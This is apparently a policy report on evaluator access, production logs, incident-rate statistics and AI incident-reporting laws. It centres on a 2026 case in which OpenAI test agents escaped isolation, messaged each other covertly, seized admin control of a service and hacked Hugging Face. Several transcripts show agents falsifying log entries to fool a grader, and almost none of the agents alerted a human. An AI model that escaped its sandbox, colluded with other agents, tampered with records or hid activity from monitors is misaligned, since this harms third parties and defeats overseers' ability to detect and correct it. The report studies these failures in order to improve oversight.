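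Even log-probabilities can reveal the width of a model's network, which a developer may want to keep secret. A language model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible next words from only 8,000 internal numbers, so every complete set of scores is a combination of the same 8,000 patterns. Someone who collected 10,000 complete sets could use ordinary linear algebra to count the patterns, which would give the network's width. A developer can make this harder by returning only a few scores at a time, which is enough for many evaluations.

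The usual way to let evaluators study a model without giving them its weights is to keep it on the developer's machines. An evaluator can send an analysis through an interface, the developer's computers run it on the model's activations, and the evaluator gets back the result. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could hide each side's material from the other. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to be more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves require all the parties to be online at once. For documents, they suggest supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

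These measures make it harder to steal a model's weights, but an evaluator working in a locked room can still write a report that reveals how the company trained the model. The same fact may matter for both safety and competition. If a developer used ten times as much computing power on a new model, evaluators would have good reason to look for new dangers, and rivals would want to know the figure. The developer could let the evaluator publish "a large increase" and keep the number private. That redaction is reasonable if the evaluator has seen the number and can say publicly whether the wording is fair.

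Security is a weaker reason for controlling which employees an evaluator meets. A careless employee might reveal a trade secret, but the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement and may have seen more sensitive material in the code. Redacting trade secrets before publication would protect them without telling the company which employees had wanted to talk to the evaluator.

Giving evaluators access takes staff time, especially at first. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle evaluators' requests and adopting common standards so that each visit does not require new negotiations. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions. Escorts would take much more staff time. If OpenAI assigned one employee to accompany each of Apollo's six people throughout their four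 months, it would use two working years. Anthropic has given METR's six people company hardware and office space, which takes more trust at the start but should require much less supervision afterwards.

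## Production logs and incident records of AI systems, 2024 to 2026

An evaluator who tests an AI model before release chooses the tasks and can usually run a few thousand of them. After release, customers may give the model millions of tasks a day, many of which no evaluator would have thought of. The developer's production log records what people asked the system to do, what it did and which tools it used. It can contain behaviour too rare to turn up in a test.

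### Once in 100,000 tasks

Suppose a model does something harmful on average once in every 100,000 tasks. The chance of seeing no cases in n tasks is

(1 − 1/100,000)^n

If a behaviour occurs in one of every 100,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no cases. The evaluator would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A service that handled a million tasks a day would log about ten cases every day.

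A test that finds no cases sets an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would find none only about 5 per cent of the time, so an evaluator who finds none can be fairly sure that the rate is lower. But at a million tasks a day, there could still be almost 3,000 cases a day.

The calculation assumes that every task carries the same risk, that tasks do not affect one another, and that the monitor recognises every case. If it recognises only half, the evaluator needs about 600,000 tasks. Uneven risk can cause a larger error. For example, the behaviour might appear only with an unusual set of tools that one customer in 1,000 uses. A log from 100 customers would then have a 90 per cent chance of including nobody who uses those tools, even if each customer contributed a million tasks.

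Tests can also overstate a risk. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments in which agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. After a hundredfold drop, a behaviour that occurred once in 1,000 test tasks would occur once in 100,000 real ones, and researchers could confirm that rate only from the production log.

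### Counting the tasks as well as the incidents

Calculating an incident rate requires an exposure count, in this case the number of tasks, as well as a list of incidents. If one developer reports 40 incidents in 200 million tasks and another reports 4 in 2 million, the second developer's reported rate is ten times the first's. The first may also have better monitors and detect a larger share of its incidents.

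Anthropic came close to publishing an incident rate in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed 141,006 of its test sessions and found that its Claude models had hacked into three companies (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). That is about 2 incidents per 100,000 sessions, but with only three cases, the true rate could easily be between 0.4 and 6.

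Even this exposure count may be too high, because the models could attack real companies only where a mistake had given them internet access. If the mistake affected 5,000 of the sessions, the rate among those was 60 per 100,000. In September Anthropic said that its first review had missed a set of sessions, which led it to a fourth incident. That incident raises the count, but nobody can update the rate without knowing how many sessions were in the missed set.

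Lists of incidents also depend on what companies choose to disclose. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI did not disclose the takeover until Reuters reported it.

### Developers' studies of their own traffic

Some developers have published studies of their logs. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. Analysts see the groups rather than the conversations. Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from its Claude.ai service and found that building web and mobile apps was the most common use, at over 10 per cent. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, whose conversations might have looked harmless individually.

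Clio protects privacy partly by discarding small groups, which makes it a poor tool for finding rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million conversations, so analysts would never see it if the system dropped every group with fewer than 25 users. To find it, they would have to know what to look for and search for it directly.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate had a denominator, the number of weekly users, but it relied on automated classification that outsiders could not repeat. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the other users, two-thirds of the people it counted would be false positives. Outsiders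 can criticise the definitions in a study like this, but they cannot check whether the conversations fit them.

Researchers can check the data themselves when users volunteer it. WildChat, a dataset from 2024, contains a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, has a million conversations with 25 different models, an average of 40,000 per model. At that sample size, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations has about a 67 per cent chance of never appearing for a given model. People who know that strangers will read their conversations may also avoid the most sensitive subjects. Both datasets consist mostly of plain conversations, so they provide little evidence of what an agent does with a company's files and passwords.

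### What OpenAI's records showed before the attack

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case so far of outsiders reading a developer's raw logs. The logs came from tests rather than from customers, but like production logs, they recorded instructions, reasoning, actions and results.

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack computer systems, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

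Some OpenAI staff saw parts of what the agents were doing, although The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the agents hacked for two months without anyone realising. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents passing messages during a cyber test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service, and responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents started another message board the next day.

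The leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered. OpenAI already had the records, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had put them together. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. It did so partly because stolen credentials it found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, a match that required records from both companies.

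OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack succeeded. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system on a case whose answer it already knew, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check its planned remedies. The system's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises. In a million tasks with ten genuine cases, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless tasks produces about 1,000 false alarms. Staff who deal with false alarms every day could easily dismiss a real alarm, as they did in June.

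### Six days with the records

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but returned twice because the records were incomplete. They describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

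| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts of agents' work | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Approximate order of events; first signs that most of the agents' activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly all messages traced to their writers; falsified entries discovered |

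The investigators could estimate how much was missing from their transcripts by comparing them with the board. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. After the third visit, the investigators could match 99 of 100 messages to an agent in their transcripts.

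OpenAI had assembled the earlier set by searching for signs of the intrusion. That was a sensible way to find the most dramatic transcripts, but not to learn what most of the agents had been doing. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had accessed the message board. The investigators had asked for broader records on 3 August, but OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead with the existing ones because collecting more would take time. If the investigators had published then, they would have had to warn readers that important events might be missing.

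They would also have missed the entries that agents falsified in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated grader rather than people. An earlier search for deception in the smaller set had found none of them.

OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs or to different runs, or a log may have accurately recorded a false result. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, so they could not ask about the discrepancy, which anyone using such logs as evidence would need to resolve.

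There was a similar doubt about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to alter it. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had done so, but could not rule it out.

### Reading the agents' reasons

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the raw reasoning in the transcripts that most agents in the attack mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI instead describes agents that hoped to cheat by finding the answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. When an analysis tool picked one main motive for each agent, about 60 per cent wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent to find solutions or records of other agents' work.

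The distinction affects the remedy. If the agents wanted answers, a developer could keep the answers off the internet, but that would do much less to stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer. A record of actions alone would look almost the same in both cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls for follow-up investigations for this reason and gives a simpler example. A model that deletes the code monitoring it may only be confused, in which case a filter that blocks such deletions will probably be enough. But if the model meant to escape oversight, it may find a way round the filter.

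The transcripts also showed that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's own records, which showed the intrusion but not what the agents were thinking.

The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, which is a large caveat to these findings. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If each transcript held 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read the whole set. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and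 it tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that it was "very credulous". The investigators had not carefully checked the figures on motives.

Access to the logs would have been nearly useless without computing power to search them. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing and raised the investigators' processing limit tenfold between their first and last visits.

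### What the investigators did not get

The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period.) They saw one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, and no message-board activity from the ten days before the rebuild. OpenAI says it had preserved the old service's storage, so some of the evidence probably still existed. The investigators had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

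They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. Like the wartime analysts, they therefore could not repeat what had happened under different conditions. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of records. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The cause of the behaviour in training was also out of scope. OpenAI investigated that itself by reviewing millions of past runs, and found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had both increased during training that contributed to the main model. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. The total alone would not have shown this change. The findings are candid, but they depend entirely on OpenAI's choice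 of records and methods.

METR wants outsiders to do this kind of work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal, under which investigators would examine which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause. METR had six days at OpenAI, but expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

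OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the investigators' report had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the places where they were unsure of the meaning. They write that the text marks any other redaction important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some judgements about drafting and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions.

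In September, Anthropic agreed to wider terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. According to The Straits Times, METR would have at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff who were free to share confidential information.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report also varied in what the reviewers could read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Because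 the two reviews covered different subjects, comparing them can't show how much the extra data contributed to that judgement.

### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. That was wrong in general, because California and the European Union had already passed laws requiring reports, but those laws did not fit this incident well.

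| Law | Deadline | Contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority |
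| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A similarly brief account | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, with its 2025 Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, cause, remedies, and any related near misses | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

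California's law, as enacted, covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying the law. Europe's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is unclear how far it applies to a research model that the developer never put on the market.

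None of these laws gives researchers a right to read the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. This protects companies that report, but researchers could not tell from an annual total whether the agents had been looking for answers or for the scorer. Even officials who read the full report could not tell from the short, plain description it contains.

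The European report is much more useful because it is meant to cover the chain of events, the cause and near misses. But the developer still writes it, and a regulator without the logs cannot independently check it.

### A proposed record

The record set out below is a proposal that no law or developer has adopted. Most of its items would have helped someone investigating the Hugging Face incident.

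| Item | What to keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the safeguards in use | The same model may behave very differently with customers' safeguards |
| Instructions | The developer's and user's instructions, and messages from other agents | Agents in the attack took assignments from one another |
| Permissions | The tools, networks and accounts open to the model | An incident is possible only where the model has the means |
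| Actions | Each use of a tool, with its time and result, in storage the agent cannot alter | The investigators had to reconstruct the times and found false entries |
| Reasoning, where the developer keeps it | The original text | Identical actions can have different motives |
| Monitor verdict | What the monitor flagged, who saw it and what they decided | Staff had dismissed an alert in June |
| Outcome | The harm and who suffered it, or a note that there was none | Near misses can give warning of later harm |
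| Exposure count | The number of comparable tasks under the same conditions | Without it there is no rate |

Developers should also keep complete records for a random sample of uneventful tasks, because an analyst cannot tell what is unusual about the failures without something to compare them with. OpenAI could make such a comparison for the Hugging Face test only because it also had a list of the tasks that the agents had not discussed on the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

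Like the sortie raid report, the record would be a form with the same questions each time, and analysts should be able to have the questions changed. Since not everyone needs to see all of it, a developer could publish the exposure counts, send the completed form to regulators and approved researchers, and let outside investigators or embedded evaluators read the raw logs on its premises.

### Objections to keeping and sharing the record

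User privacy is the strongest objection to giving researchers access to production logs. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers. Removing names may not be enough to protect them, because a conversation about a rare illness in a small town can still identify someone. Developers can remove personal details automatically, have researchers read the remaining text only on site, log everything researchers open and prohibit any attempt to identify users. They can also delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep the rest of the record longer.

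A rule that deleted all logs after 30 days would have erased the earliest records of the incident, because agents posted their first known message on 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. An alert should therefore stop the deletion of related records until someone has investigated. There is much less reason to delete the logs of a developer's own tests, and these are the obvious records to share first. OpenAI says the incident had no impact on customer data, so user privacy was no obstacle to sharing most of its test logs.

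An agent that works for a business customer, such as a hospital or a bank, may copy patients' files or unpublished accounts into its log, and the customer's contract may forbid the developer to keep them. The developer could still record which tool the agent used, whether a monitor flagged a problem and how the task ended, without storing the documents. Customers could keep the full log themselves and agree in advance to release it after a serious incident. Some would refuse, and they might well be the ones with the most sensitive uses, so published rates should come with the share of tasks they exclude.

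Someone could also use the logs of an attack to repeat it, and the logs may contain passwords that still work. Developers should replace those passwords and give other companies time to repair their software before releasing technical details. The public needs to know what the agents were trying to do, what they reached and what stopped them, but seldom needs the working method. An agent's reasoning may also reveal trade secrets about how the developer trained it. Publishing a paraphrase of the reasoning is acceptable if an outsider has read the original, as happened in August.

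Legal exposure may be the main reason records are thin. A detailed account of a company's mistakes helps anyone who wants to sue it, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. OpenAI's outside experts on the incident, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked partly to assist its lawyers, which can let a company keep some of the experts' analysis confidential in court. Under American aviation law, people who sue for damages after a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, but they can still seek the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect an honest analysis of an incident without hiding the logs from people the system harmed.

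The exposure count raises few of these problems because it contains no conversations or methods of attack, though rivals could learn from it how much business a developer has. A company worried about this could round 212 million tasks to 200 million, which would change the calculated rate by only 6 per cent.
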